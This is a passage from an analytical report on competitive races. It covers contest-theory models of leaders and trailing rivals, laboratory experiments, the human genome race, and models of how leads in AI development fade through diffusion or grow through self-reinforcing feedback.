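Whether the rival gives up also depends on whether there will be another prize. *To Fight or to Give Up?* examines a contest in which whoever is ahead at a fixed deadline wins. Effort is high while the players are level but collapses quickly once one of them takes the lead, and a larger prize doesn't necessarily increase total effort. Clark and Nilssen (2018), in *Keep on fighting*, model a series of contests in which earlier wins give a head start in later ones. There is always a stage at which the player who is behind makes more effort, on average, than the leader, and this is most likely when that player is far behind or the series is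 nearly over.

### Leads that harm their holder

A lead can also weaken the leader's own incentive to work, sometimes so much that the leader loses. This can happen in a search contest, where firms look for the best design before a deadline. *Head Starts and Doomed Losers* (Chen, Jiang and Knyazev, 2016) studies head starts in such contests.

Suppose the prize is 100. Each test costs 6 and produces a new design at random. Neither firm can see the other's results. The leader starts with a design that only one new design in ten would beat.

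The follower's next test has a 10 percent chance of putting it ahead. That chance is worth 10, so the follower keeps testing until it finds a better design. Each test also gives the leader a 10 percent chance of improving on its own design. But an improvement helps the leader only if the follower has also found a design better than the leader's current one, and then the leader's new design has a 50 percent chance of beating the follower's. A test is worth at most 5 to the leader, which is less than it costs, so the leader stops.

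With time for 12 tests before the deadline, the follower overtakes the leader 72 percent of the time, and with 24 tests, 92 percent. The damage occurs only when the head start is medium-sized. If only one new design in twenty could beat the leader's, a test would be worth 5 to the follower, which would give up and let the leader win without spending anything. If one in seven could beat it, a test could be worth about 7 to the leader, so the leader would have a reason to continue.

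Experiments have found leaders who slacken in this way. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2019) studied a search contest with a public leaderboard. Leaders tended to search less than followers, and both searched less as the leader's best result improved.

Leaders may also procrastinate. In *Chasing Contests*, Chen and Liu (2025) model a race to make two breakthroughs before a deadline. The leader already has one, but it gives too much weight to immediate effort compared with later rewards. Early on, it can put off work and still hope to win, so it does nothing. It starts only when the deadline is so close that further delay would hurt its chances. The follower, which doesn't procrastinate, works from the beginning but gives up if it hasn't made its first breakthrough by a certain time.

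If the organiser announces the follower's first breakthrough, the leader starts earlier. Secrecy keeps the follower in the race for at least as long as an announcement would, and possibly longer, because pursuing a second breakthrough is worth more while the leader is still idle. As in the race with delayed observation, the follower benefits when the leader doesn't know how close the follower is.

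Chen and Liu offer Nokia's slow response to smartphones as a business example. It fits their account, but their paper does not test whether procrastination caused Nokia's decline. Their result also depends on a fixed deadline, which many technological races don't have.

### What people and firms do when they fall behind

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) used a Montreal laboratory to test a version of the race with steps. Their 94 participants played 470 races in randomly matched pairs. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20. In each round a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2, or buy two for 0.8. When both players invested, each received an extra point to represent learning from the other.

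Some pairs started level, while in others one player was two or four points ahead. The theory predicts that a player two or more points behind will stop investing, and that the leader will then buy one point per round until the end.

Average effort, on a scale from 0 to 2, followed the predicted order.

| Position at the start of the round | Long races (players start at or near 0) | Short races (players start at 8 or more) |
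|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |

Players who were behind gave up much less readily than the theory predicts. At two points behind, they stopped investing only 21 percent of the time and chose the highest effort 61 percent of the time. At four points behind, they stopped 53 percent of the time. At five or more points behind, 94 percent of their decisions matched the theory.

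Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time, so rivals who persisted from behind rarely succeeded. Leaders who were two points ahead chose the highest effort 73 percent of the time, although in theory they could have relaxed. In long races that began with a two-point gap, pairs lost 20 percent of the profit they could have made together. Players' choices moved closer to the theory's predictions in the second half of the sessions, so inexperience probably explains part of the excess effort.

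The full prize was worth only five Canadian dollars and a round of maximum effort cost 20 cents, so players may have continued because they disliked losing. A company that must commit billions would have more reason to calculate carefully.

Kassab and Xie report that earlier experiments gave mixed results. Zizzo (2002) found that leaders did not invest more than followers. Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stronger competition raised investment by firms that were level with their rivals but reduced it among firms that were behind.

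Evidence from real industries points more towards rivals trying to catch up than giving up. Among the field studies Doraszelski reviews, Khanna (1995) found that makers of high-end computers tried to catch up when they fell behind the technological frontier. Lerner (1997) found that disk drive makers trailing the industry leader were more likely to innovate than the leader. Grabowski and Baxter (1973) found that chemical firms raised their research spending when their rivals did.

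These findings don't refute the models in which followers quit. Makers of computers and disk drives compete over successive generations of products, so a firm that loses in one can try again in the next. Studies of firms active in an industry may also miss those that gave up and left. Lerner's result concerns innovation rather than spending, so it doesn't show that the followers spent more.

The race to sequence the human genome had a clearer finish line. The company Celera Genomics entered in 1998 even though the publicly funded Human Genome Project was well ahead. The project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increasing its pace in 1999. Celera still completed a draft in 2000, and Doraszelski counts it as the winner.

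### What the rival has to believe

A rival should give up only if it expects catching up to cost more than it is worth once the leader has responded. In the race with steps, drawing level was worth 10 and cost 3, so the follower should give up only if it thinks there is less than a 30 percent chance that the leader will be slow. A follower that puts the chance at 40 percent should continue, even though it expects that it will probably fail.

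The rival must also believe that second place is worth little, or it will not give up. In the two-stage race, the follower quit because drawing level would cost 30 and was worth only 20. If the loser received 30 for staying in until the end, drawing level would be worth 35, and the follower would continue.

When the lead is tiny, the rival gives up only if it is almost certain that the leader won't quit. The leader with a week's head start has to get through one week in which its prospects are poor. Staying in for that week would cost the rival about 1.4, and if the leader quit, the rival would have a race worth about 25 to itself. So a 6 percent chance that the leader runs out of money or loses interest is enough to make the rival stay. With a month's head start, the leader would expect a profit even if the rival never quit, so it wouldn't depend on the rival leaving.

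## Spending first, and being able to add more later

In the patent races, a rival that was behind mostly had to decide whether to stay in or quit. But a rival can also stay in and spend less, or start small and add money after seeing what the leader does. The leader has the same choices. The result depends on who spends first, what the other side can see and whether either side can change its spending later.

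### A contest in which money buys a chance

Economists often study these choices with a model Gordon Tullock developed for lobbying, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If two firms lobby for the same contract and spend 30 and 10, their chances are 75 and 25 percent, and neither gets its money back. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, lists research races, advertising and elections among the model's other uses. Money spent early counts the same as money spent late, unlike in the race to 1,000 units, so the order of moves matters only because one side may see what the other has spent.

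Suppose the prize is worth 900 to each side, and the leader's expertise makes its effort count double. If the leader spends x and the rival spends y, their expected profits are

leader: 900 · 2x / (2x + y) − x

rival: 900 · y / (2x + y) − y

Each side should keep spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. For the leader, this happens when 1,800y / (2x + y)² = 1, and for the rival when 1,800x / (2x + y)² = 1.

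If both choose at the same time, both conditions must hold, so x and y are equal. Replacing y with x gives 1,800x / 9x² = 1, so x = 200. Each side spends 200, and the leader wins two times in three. The leader expects a profit of 400 and the rival expects 100.

### Choosing in turn

If the leader spends first and the rival sees the amount, the rival's condition gives its best response, y = √(1,800x) − 2x. The leader can predict this response and substitute it into its own profit, which becomes √(1,800x) − x and is highest at x = 450. The rival's best response is then to spend nothing, because the first unit it spent would buy a 1 in 901 chance of winning 900, which is worth slightly less than one unit.

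If the rival spends first, the leader's best response is x = (√(1,800y) − y) / 2. The rival's profit is then √(450y) − y, which is highest at y = 112.5. The leader then spends about 169.

| Order of moves | Leader spends | Rival spends | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 200 | 200 | 67% | 400 | 100 |
| Leader first | 450 | 0 | 100% | 450 | 0 |
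| Rival first | 169 | 112.5 | 75% | 506 | 112.5 |

Both sides do better when the rival spends first than when they spend at the same time, because they respond to each other's spending in opposite ways.

| Amount the other side spends | Rival's best response | Leader's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 112.5 | 225 | 169 |
| 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 | 135 | 217 |
| 450 | 0 | 225 |

A leader that goes first spends heavily to discourage the rival, because the more one-sided the contest becomes, the less extra effort is worth to the rival. If the rival goes first, it spends little, since spending more would make the contest closer and extra effort worth more to the leader. The rival's low spending leads the leader to spend less too.

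Dixit's *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987) established this pattern more generally. If the favourite, the side more likely to win, can commit first, it spends more than it would if both sides moved together. An underdog that can commit first spends less. With many competitors, any one that can commit first spends more than it otherwise would, as long as none of its opponents is an odds-on favourite.

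In the example, each side does better by committing first than by both moving at the same time. But the leader does better still by going second, when it expects 506 instead of the 450 it expects from going first. The rival gets nothing if it goes second. If they could choose the order, the rival would go first and the leader would let it. Romano and Yildirim (2005), in *On the endogeneity of Cournot–Nash and Stackelberg equilibria*, credit this result to Baik and Shogren and to Leininger, who assumed that each side can act in only one of two periods and publicly commits to that period in advance.

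In a laboratory experiment, *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) found that favourites who moved first did spend more than they would in the simultaneous-move equilibrium. Underdogs often chose their best response. Total spending was significantly higher than in the simultaneous-move equilibrium. In the example, total spending also rises when the leader goes first, from 400 to 450.

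### When the rival can add more later

The peaceful outcome, in which the rival spends 112.5 and the leader spends 169, depends on the rival stopping at 112.5. If the rival can add more, it will raise its total to about 214, its best response to the leader's 169. This increases its chance of winning from 25 to 39 percent and its expected profit from 112.5 to about 135. The leader's expected profit falls from 506 to 382, which is less than it would get if both spent at the same time.

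The leader can foresee this, so it won't stop at 169. If it can add more too, both sides continue until each has spent 200, and the rival gains nothing from its small first investment. If only the rival can add more, the small first investment leaves it even worse off. The leader responds with about 328, just enough to deter the rival from adding anything, and the rival's expected profit is only 19.

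The leader's 450 doesn't have this weakness. Once the leader has spent the money and can't recover it, the rival's best total is zero, both now and later. Being able to add more later therefore makes the rival's restraint impossible to believe, but it doesn't weaken the leader's threat.

Romano and Yildirim prove this for a contest with two rounds. Each side chooses how much to spend in the first round, sees what the other spent, and can then add to its own spending but not reduce it. The favourite can bring about the outcome in which it leads, but the underdog can't do the same, because the underdog would want to raise its spending in the second round. Adding more rounds doesn't change the possible outcomes or the profits, provided that early and late spending cost the same. Yildirim also studies contests of this kind in a separate paper, *Contests with multiple rounds* (2005).

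The two economists also find that the leader's 450 is one of many equilibria. Any amount from 200 to 450 is possible for the leader, as long as the rival has chosen its best response to it.

| Leader spends | Rival spends | Leader's expected profit | Rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 100 |
| 300 | 135 | 435 | 30 |
| 450 | 0 | 450 | 0 |

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do in the first round. If the rival spends 200 immediately, the leader can't drive it out by spending more, because the rival has already spent its money. The leader's best choice is then to spend 200 as well. The rival can therefore protect itself by spending early. If it saves all its money for later, the leader has a reason to spend 450.

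Early spending is also risky for the rival because both sides choose in the first round without seeing each other's choice. Each may spend an amount that would be sensible if it were right about the other, and still do badly because it guessed wrong. If the rival spends 200 and the leader spends 450, for example, the rival expects to lose 36. The leader expects a profit of 286, compared with the 400 it would have made by matching the rival.

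### When early money costs more

If spending early costs slightly more, most of these equilibria disappear. Romano and Yildirim show that either both sides then wait until the second round, or one side spends early and the other waits. A side that knows it won't change the other's behaviour has no reason to pay extra to spend early.

In the example, if early spending costs 5 percent more, the leader spends 408 in the first round and the rival responds by spending 41 in the second. The leader expects a profit of 429. Its profit from going first falls as the extra cost rises, reaching 400 at 12.5 percent, the same as it would get by waiting. Above 12.5 percent, both sides wait and each spends 200.

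This threshold is low for equipment that quickly becomes cheaper. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, as Gottbrath and colleagues assume, a machine bought three months early costs about 12.5 percent more for the same power. A leader that had to buy any earlier to influence the rival would do better to wait. But the contest model leaves out the work the machines could do in those three months. If they could start producing results immediately, the leader would have a separate reason to buy early.

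### Several competitors in a row

When two competitors are equally skilled, the order of moves makes no difference in this model. Each spends a quarter of the prize whether they move together or in turn. With three or more equally skilled competitors, those who move earlier spend more and earn more than those who move later. Hinnosaar proves this for any number of identical players who each choose once, and for any rule about when players learn what earlier ones have spent.

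*Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) compares different orders in which three players can move in a contest. The results below scale that contest to a prize of 900.

| Order of moves | Spending by player 1, 2 and 3 | Expected profit of player 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 200, 200, 200 | 100, 100, 100 |
| One first, then two together | 338, 169, 169 | 113, 56, 56 |
| One after another | 323, 237, 150 | 87, 63, 40 |

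With three players, the first gains from going first if the other two then move at the same time. If all three move in turn, the first still earns more than the others, but less than if all three had moved at once, because the second player has a reason to spend more to discourage the third, which also hurts the first. So a leader with several rivals can't assume that it will do better by going first than by moving at the same time as them.

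Players also spend more in total when they can see what others have spent. In Hinnosaar's model, five players moving in turn spend more in total than 24 players moving at once. Players who know that later players will see what they spend put in extra to discourage them, and the later players cut back by less than that extra amount.

These results depend on every player knowing everyone else's value for the prize and cost of effort. Deng, Fu and colleagues drop this assumption in *Contests with Sequential Entry and Incomplete Information*, where the player with the highest effort always wins. Players can see how much effort earlier players made, but average effort no longer falls steadily from the first player to the last. Players in Hinnosaar's model also can't add to their effort later, so his result doesn't show that an early mover keeps its advantage over rivals that can.

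### What it takes to deter a rival

Early spending deters a rival only if the rival can see it, the leader can't take it back, and the amount is large enough. Each condition is hard to meet in practice.

Spending first keeps the rival out only if the rival can see how much the leader has spent. If the rival stayed out without seeing the amount, the leader could win with a token sum. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to believe that the leader has spent 450, and both sides spend 200, as they would if they moved at the same time. A leader might let the rival inspect a data centre without revealing much about its methods, but research spending is harder to prove without giving something away.

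A leader's visible spending can also help a rival that can adjust its own. *Contests with revisions* (Dechenaux and Mago, 2023) reports an experiment in which one player sometimes learned what the other had spent and could then revise its own spending. In the version where a player's chance of winning was proportional to its spending, theory predicts that this information gives the informed player no advantage, but that player did gain one when the other's spending was likely to be revealed. Both sides also spent more than theory predicts. A leader that shows its spending to deter rivals may therefore give useful information to a rival that isn't deterred.

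Romano and Yildirim point out that the first round would be meaningless if a side could freely withdraw its early effort. Once the rival had decided to stay out, the leader would want most of its 450 back, and a rival that expected this would stay in.

Most equipment is somewhere in between, because its owner can resell it at a loss. A leader that can recover a share r of what it paid keeps a unit of effort only if that unit adds at least r to its expected winnings. When the rival also chooses its best response, the leader can credibly hold at most 1,800 / (2 + r)² units.

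| Share the leader can recover | Most it can credibly hold | Rival spends | Rival's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 0 | 0% |
| A quarter | 356 | 89 | 11% |
| Half | 288 | 144 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 200 | 33% |

With a resale value of one half, a leader that had bought 450 would sell 162 of it as soon as the rival entered. Chips that other companies want to buy or rent therefore deter a rival less than an equally expensive specialised plant that nobody else can use, although being able to resell them makes them a safer investment for the leader.

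An announcement is an even weaker deterrent if the leader has not spent the money. If the leader announces 450 but has spent only 100, the rival should count only the 100. The leader would spend more than that anyway, so the early 100 has no effect and both sides end up spending 200. Romano and Yildirim show that an early investment changes the outcome only if it is larger than what the leader would have spent if both sides had chosen at the same time.

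Once sunk spending exceeds 200, each additional unit makes the rival spend a little less. With 250 already spent, the rival cuts its spending to about 171, and at 450 it gives up.

The leader wants to spend as much as 450 only because its effort counts double. If its effort counted one and a half times as much as the rival's, the leader would have to spend 600 to keep the rival out. Its profit would then be 300, less than the 324 it could get by moving at the same time as the rival. The leader would do best to spend about 338 and let the rival compete with 169. If its effort counted three times as much, the leader could keep the rival out by spending 300, for a profit of 600.

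Deterrence also becomes more expensive if the rival wants the prize more. If winning were worth 1,350 to the rival and still 900 to the leader, the leader would have to spend 675 to keep the rival out, leaving a profit of 225. The leader would expect a higher profit, 294, if both moved at the same time. The rival's wealth makes no difference in these calculations, because a rival stays out when competing isn't worth the money, even if it could easily afford to compete. A very rich rival that also cares a great deal about winning is therefore much harder to deter than one that is only rich.

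### The race to sequence the human genome

According to Doraszelski's account of the race, the Human Genome Project was ahead of Celera. But in 1998 Celera tried to change the public project's plans with a bold first move. The public project had begun in 1990 with a 15-year timetable and a budget of about $3 billion. By the spring of 1998 it had built maps and trained laboratories, but had finished only a few percent of the sequence.

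In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a new company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of that budget. They planned to use several hundred new automated machines and a faster method that broke the whole genome into fragments and used a computer to put them back in order. Venter suggested that the public project could sequence the mouse genome instead.

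This did not make the public project withdraw, if that was the aim. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding so that the Sanger Centre near Cambridge could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. That autumn, the American agencies moved the completion date up to 2003 and added a goal of finishing a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000 and gave three large laboratories about $80 million more.

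Celera's announcement was visible, but very little of the investment was irreversible in May 1998. The company had no working laboratory, and the machines it planned to use were only just becoming available. Its parent company made those machines and sold them to other laboratories, so it would still have had a use for them if the project had been cancelled. The public funders had good reason to treat the announcement as a plan that might still change.

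Even if Celera had already paid for its full investment, the public laboratories might not have been deterred, because coming second was worth much more to them than it is in the model. They wanted the sequence to be free for anyone to use, while Celera planned to charge for access to its database, so a public version would be valuable even if it arrived later.

The direction of the response fits the model, in which a leader's best response to a large investment by a rival is to spend more. In the example, though, the leader never spends more than 225, compared with 200 if both move at once, and the public project's increase was much larger. Some of that increase probably had nothing to do with Celera, since the new machines would have made faster sequencing possible anyway. We can't tell from the race how much the project would have sped up without a competitor.

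The two sides also helped each other, whereas in the contest model one side's spending can only hurt the other. The public laboratories released new sequence data daily, and Celera used it in its own assembly, so some of the extra public money also improved Celera's result.

On 26 June 2000, Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American part of the public project, joined President Clinton at the White House to announce that both sides had a draft, though neither sequence was complete. Both sides published their drafts in the same week of February 2001, and the public project finished its more accurate version in April 2003. Doraszelski's conclusion that Celera won is reasonable if the goal was to have a draft first. But Celera, which had started eight years later, had to share the announcement, and the public project was giving away a similar product for free.

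## Leads that fade and leads that grow

In the genome race, part of the leader's spending helped its rival, because Celera could use the data that the public laboratories released every day. A lead shrinks when a rival can use the leader's work in this way. But being ahead can bring in money, customers and better tools, which help the leader get further ahead. Whether a rival can catch up by spending more later depends partly on which effect is stronger.

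### Why a six-month lead can take a year to erase

Gan models leaks by splitting the rival's monthly progress into two parts. One is its own research, a. The other is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap G each month:

rival's monthly progress = a + δ·G

Suppose the leader gains 100 units a month and is 600 units ahead, a time lead of six months. The rival also gains 100 units a month, 20 from its own research and 80 from diffusion, so δ is 80/600, or 13.3 percent. If the leader stopped, the rival would take longer than six months to catch up, because its gains from diffusion would shrink as the gap closed.

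| Months after the leader stops | Gap | Rival's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 100 |
| 3 | 353 | 67 |
| 6 | 187 | 45 |
| 9 | 76 | 30 |
| 12 | 1 | 20 |

Own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month and diffusion a fixed share of what remains. After t months the gap is therefore

(G + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

which reaches zero after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. In the example, δG/a is 80/20, or 4, and ln(5)/0.133 is about 12 months.

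The more a rival depends on diffusion, the longer it takes to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan estimates that 81 percent of the rival's initial progress comes from diffusion, but this figure is very sensitive to the assumed time lead of six months. The scenario behind the estimate allows for a lead of four to eight months, and the simple formula gives a share of 94 percent at four months and 58 percent at eight.

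Two rivals that are equally far behind can also pose very different threats. In Gan's simulations, a rival six months behind catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12 if diffusion provides 41 percent of its initial progress. One that relies entirely on its own research catches up in six months, or 4.4 if it also has as much compute as the leader.

### Chasing a leader that keeps moving

If the leader keeps advancing by v units a month, the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + δG. It stops changing when the two are equal, at a gap of

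(v − a) / δ

A gap larger than this shrinks and a smaller one grows, so the gap settles at this size. In the example, that is (100 − 20)/0.133, or about 600, which is why the rival could match the leader's pace without getting any closer.

| Leader's monthly progress | Rival's own research | Resting gap | Time lead in months | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 600 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
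| 200 | 20 | 1,350 | 6.75 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 20 | 225 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 40 | 450 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 80 | 150 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

If the leader doubles its speed, the gap more than doubles, but the time lead grows only from 6 months to 6.75. The time lead is the gap divided by the leader's speed v, or (1 − a/v)/δ. It can't exceed 1/δ, which is 7.5 months here, however fast the leader goes, because a larger gap gives the rival more to copy.

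The formula also implies a limit to what the rival can gain by spending more. Doubling its own research would cut its lag behind the leader from six months to 4.5. To catch up, it would need five times as much research of its own, because diffusion contributes nothing once the gap has closed. If pace grows with the square root of compute, that takes 25 times the compute. A smaller investment narrows the gap but never puts the rival ahead while the leader maintains its speed. A narrower gap may be enough in a continuing contest, but not in one won by whoever finishes first.

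If the leader slows down so much that v is smaller than a, the resting gap is negative and the rival eventually passes it. In the example, a leader that slowed to 10 units a month would lose its lead after 16.5 months. In Gan's full simulation, the leader has much more room to slow down. It could cut the share of its compute that goes into capability research from 50 percent to 0.86 percent and stay ahead, although at 0.5 percent the rival would pass it after about 20 months. The leader has this much room only because Gan assumes that the rival does very little research of its own.

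### How knowledge gets out

δ covers several ways a leader's knowledge can reach rivals. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists leaks, spies and selling products that others can copy. Tom Davidson adds examples from AI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph showing how results improved with more computing time spent on answers. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of one they have paid to use, or reverse-engineer a chip or a robot.

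These channels differ in how much the leader would lose by closing them. Better protection against spies costs money, but keeping a product off the market also loses the leader its sales. A government that wanted to stop diffusion would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad, even though each would gain from doing so.

Secrecy also has a limited effect in Gan's simulations. If the leader could halve δ, the rival's catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the rival's own research by a quarter, for instance by restricting its access to chips, would raise the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

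A rival that gets hold of the leader's knowledge may need a long time to use it. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to make its first atomic bomb. Even with stolen designs, a rival has to build the factories and train people to run them.

### Leads that finance themselves

In Gan's simple formula, the leader's speed doesn't depend on how far ahead it is, but in the full simulations, better AI speeds up its owner's research. Tobias Sytsma's model for RAND covers this effect and other ways a lead can reinforce itself. It tracks three gaps between a leading and a trailing economy: how good their AI is (technology), how widely they use it (deployment) and how much computing equipment they have to run it on (hardware). Sytsma assumes that AI can do any work a human can, so these gaps largely determine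 which economy is richer.

If hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year as follows, once any temporary head start is over:

change in technology gap = λx · (technology gap) + β · (deployment gap)

change in deployment gap = ρ · (technology gap) + λz · (deployment gap)

The numbers λx and λz describe what each gap does by itself. A negative value means that it fades, for example because the rival copies the leader. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI widely, and ρ how much better AI increases its use. Both gaps eventually close if

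λx + λz < 0 and λx · λz > β · ρ

Suppose both gaps start at the same size and fade at 20 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap gains back 10 percent a year from the other, so both shrink. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap gains 30 percent, so both grow, and the leader pulls away even though the rival keeps copying it. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

The technology gap can also grow without deployment. If the leader uses its AI to speed up its AI research, λx may be positive, which means that a technology lead causes further growth in the lead. This is the mechanism behind an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

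A third mechanism matters when hardware is scarce. The leader can't use its AI more widely until it has more machines, but it can buy them with its higher income. It then learns from running more AI, improves its technology and earns more. If the technology and hardware gaps both fade at 20 percent a year, and each unit of income gap adds 0.1 units a year to the hardware gap, the lead grows whenever β is above 0.2. A chip shortage therefore doesn't necessarily help the rival, because the richer side can get more chips sooner.

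### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment adjusted quickly to differences in productivity in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. He recorded how often the economies converged and how often the leader's income reached 100 times the rival's within 20 years.

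| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A hundredfold gap would leave the rival almost no chance of catching up through spending. If the leader put a tenth of its income into hardware, the rival would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that investment. The other runs counted as diverging had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20. In those, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the rival.

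A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how many runs converged. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the head start only sets how large the gap is when they become dominant. A short lead can therefore become decisive, and a long one can disappear.

### How much of this is assumed

The shares in the table depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5 percent of runs. When λx is positive, the economies cannot converge under any combination of the other values in his ranges. At most about 37.5 percent of runs could therefore have converged, and more than half of those did.

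Hundredfold gaps depend even more on whether λx is positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. About 2,500 runs in all should have had a positive λx, so roughly 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the other 1,500. We can use these rates to estimate how often such gaps would occur under different assumptions about how likely a lead in AI is to feed itself.

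| Chance that a technology lead feeds itself | Chance of a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as in the simulations) | 51% |

In his essay for RAND, Sytsma concludes from the simulations that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". That is hard to accept when 96 percent of the extreme outcomes required an AI lead that reinforces itself, which nobody has yet observed over a period of years. His finding that a lead can become overwhelming without this is still important, but such leads appeared in only 82 runs, almost all of which involved reinvesting income in hardware.

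The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough calculation. Sytsma starts from the recent pace of AI software improvement, equivalent to doubling the available compute every six months, and supposes that automating AI research would quadruple that pace. He then assumes that half of this improvement matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after the rival copies the leader. If only a twentieth remained, the limit would be about 0.1. A technology gap left to itself doubles in about 17 months at 0.5, but takes seven years to double at 0.1.

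The lower limit may also be too cautious. At −0.30, the fastest fading in Sytsma's range, a technology gap takes more than two years to halve. In Gan's simulation, diffusion alone would halve it in six and a half months. The two measure technology differently, and Gan's rate comes from a scenario rather than data, so we can't tell from either figure how fast leads fade. If the deployment gap fades at 20 percent a year and the technology gap at Gan's rate, β and ρ would both have to exceed about 0.5, instead of 0.2, for the flywheel to make the lead grow.

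The model also doesn't let the rival choose to invest more when it falls behind, which is the decision central to this report's question. The rival's efforts to catch up are instead part of the fixed fading rates. Sytsma notes that if those efforts grew stronger as the gap widened, unlimited divergence would become a very large but finite gap, much like Gan's resting gap.

### Slowing the leader down

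Sytsma lets the rival try to hold the leader back. Once the leader is five times as rich, the rival adopts one of two policies and keeps it for the rest of the 20 years. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to what it needs to expand its computing equipment. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

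| Policy | Hundredfold gap averted when the lead feeds itself | Hundredfold gap averted in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on reinvesting its income, because it interrupts that process at several points. When a lead is self-reinforcing, denial mostly delays its growth. Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap in those cases, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Acting before the leader was five times as rich helped, but even the earliest strong denial prevented only about a quarter of these gaps.

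The policy does poorly against self-improvement partly because it changes so little. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive draws range up to 0.50, so λx would stay positive in almost nine out of ten of those draws. A policy that cut the leader's research speed more severely might do much better. The 92.8 percent is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

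### Can a lead survive faster progress?

Kokotajlo's 2019 post, which used no formal simulations, started a dispute about the same question. He assumed that AI would transform the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects contributing. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage under those conditions at 30 percent or more. Many people thought none could, since it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

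He began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else at some point in the industrial era could have conquered the world. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. One weakness of this comparison is that armies depend on the economy around them. The German army of 1939, moved back to 1910, would soon have run short of supplies that the world of 1910 couldn't provide.

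To explain how one project could get that far ahead, Kokotajlo supposed that each project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones. A project can then lead by keeping more secret ideas than any single competitor, even if its competitors together produce more ideas than it does.

Critics doubted that a project could afford to keep its discoveries to itself. A company that sells its technology can spend the revenue on more research, while one that hoards it has to rely on investors' money. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind had lost money for years with the support of its parent company. But that may work only while AI is a small part of the economy. If competitors' revenues and budgets doubled every year, a project that started with the same budget and never increased it would have an eighth as much to spend after three years. It could reduce this disadvantage by selling access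 to its AI without revealing how it works, as search engine companies do. A government could also tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project.

Another objection was that the other projects could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo replied that sharing AI research is harder than organising a trade embargo, because progress depends on a few talented people working closely together. A successful coalition would also be one very large project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

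Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument because of a mistake that, as far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 300 more ideas than its closest competitor, and both gain about 100 a month, mostly from published research. The project is three months ahead. If published research speeds up until both gain 1,000 ideas a month, a lead of 300 ideas puts the project only nine days ahead. To stay three months ahead, it would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

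If every project kept all its ideas secret, the time lead would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. When most progress comes from shared research, the time lead shrinks, as it would if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

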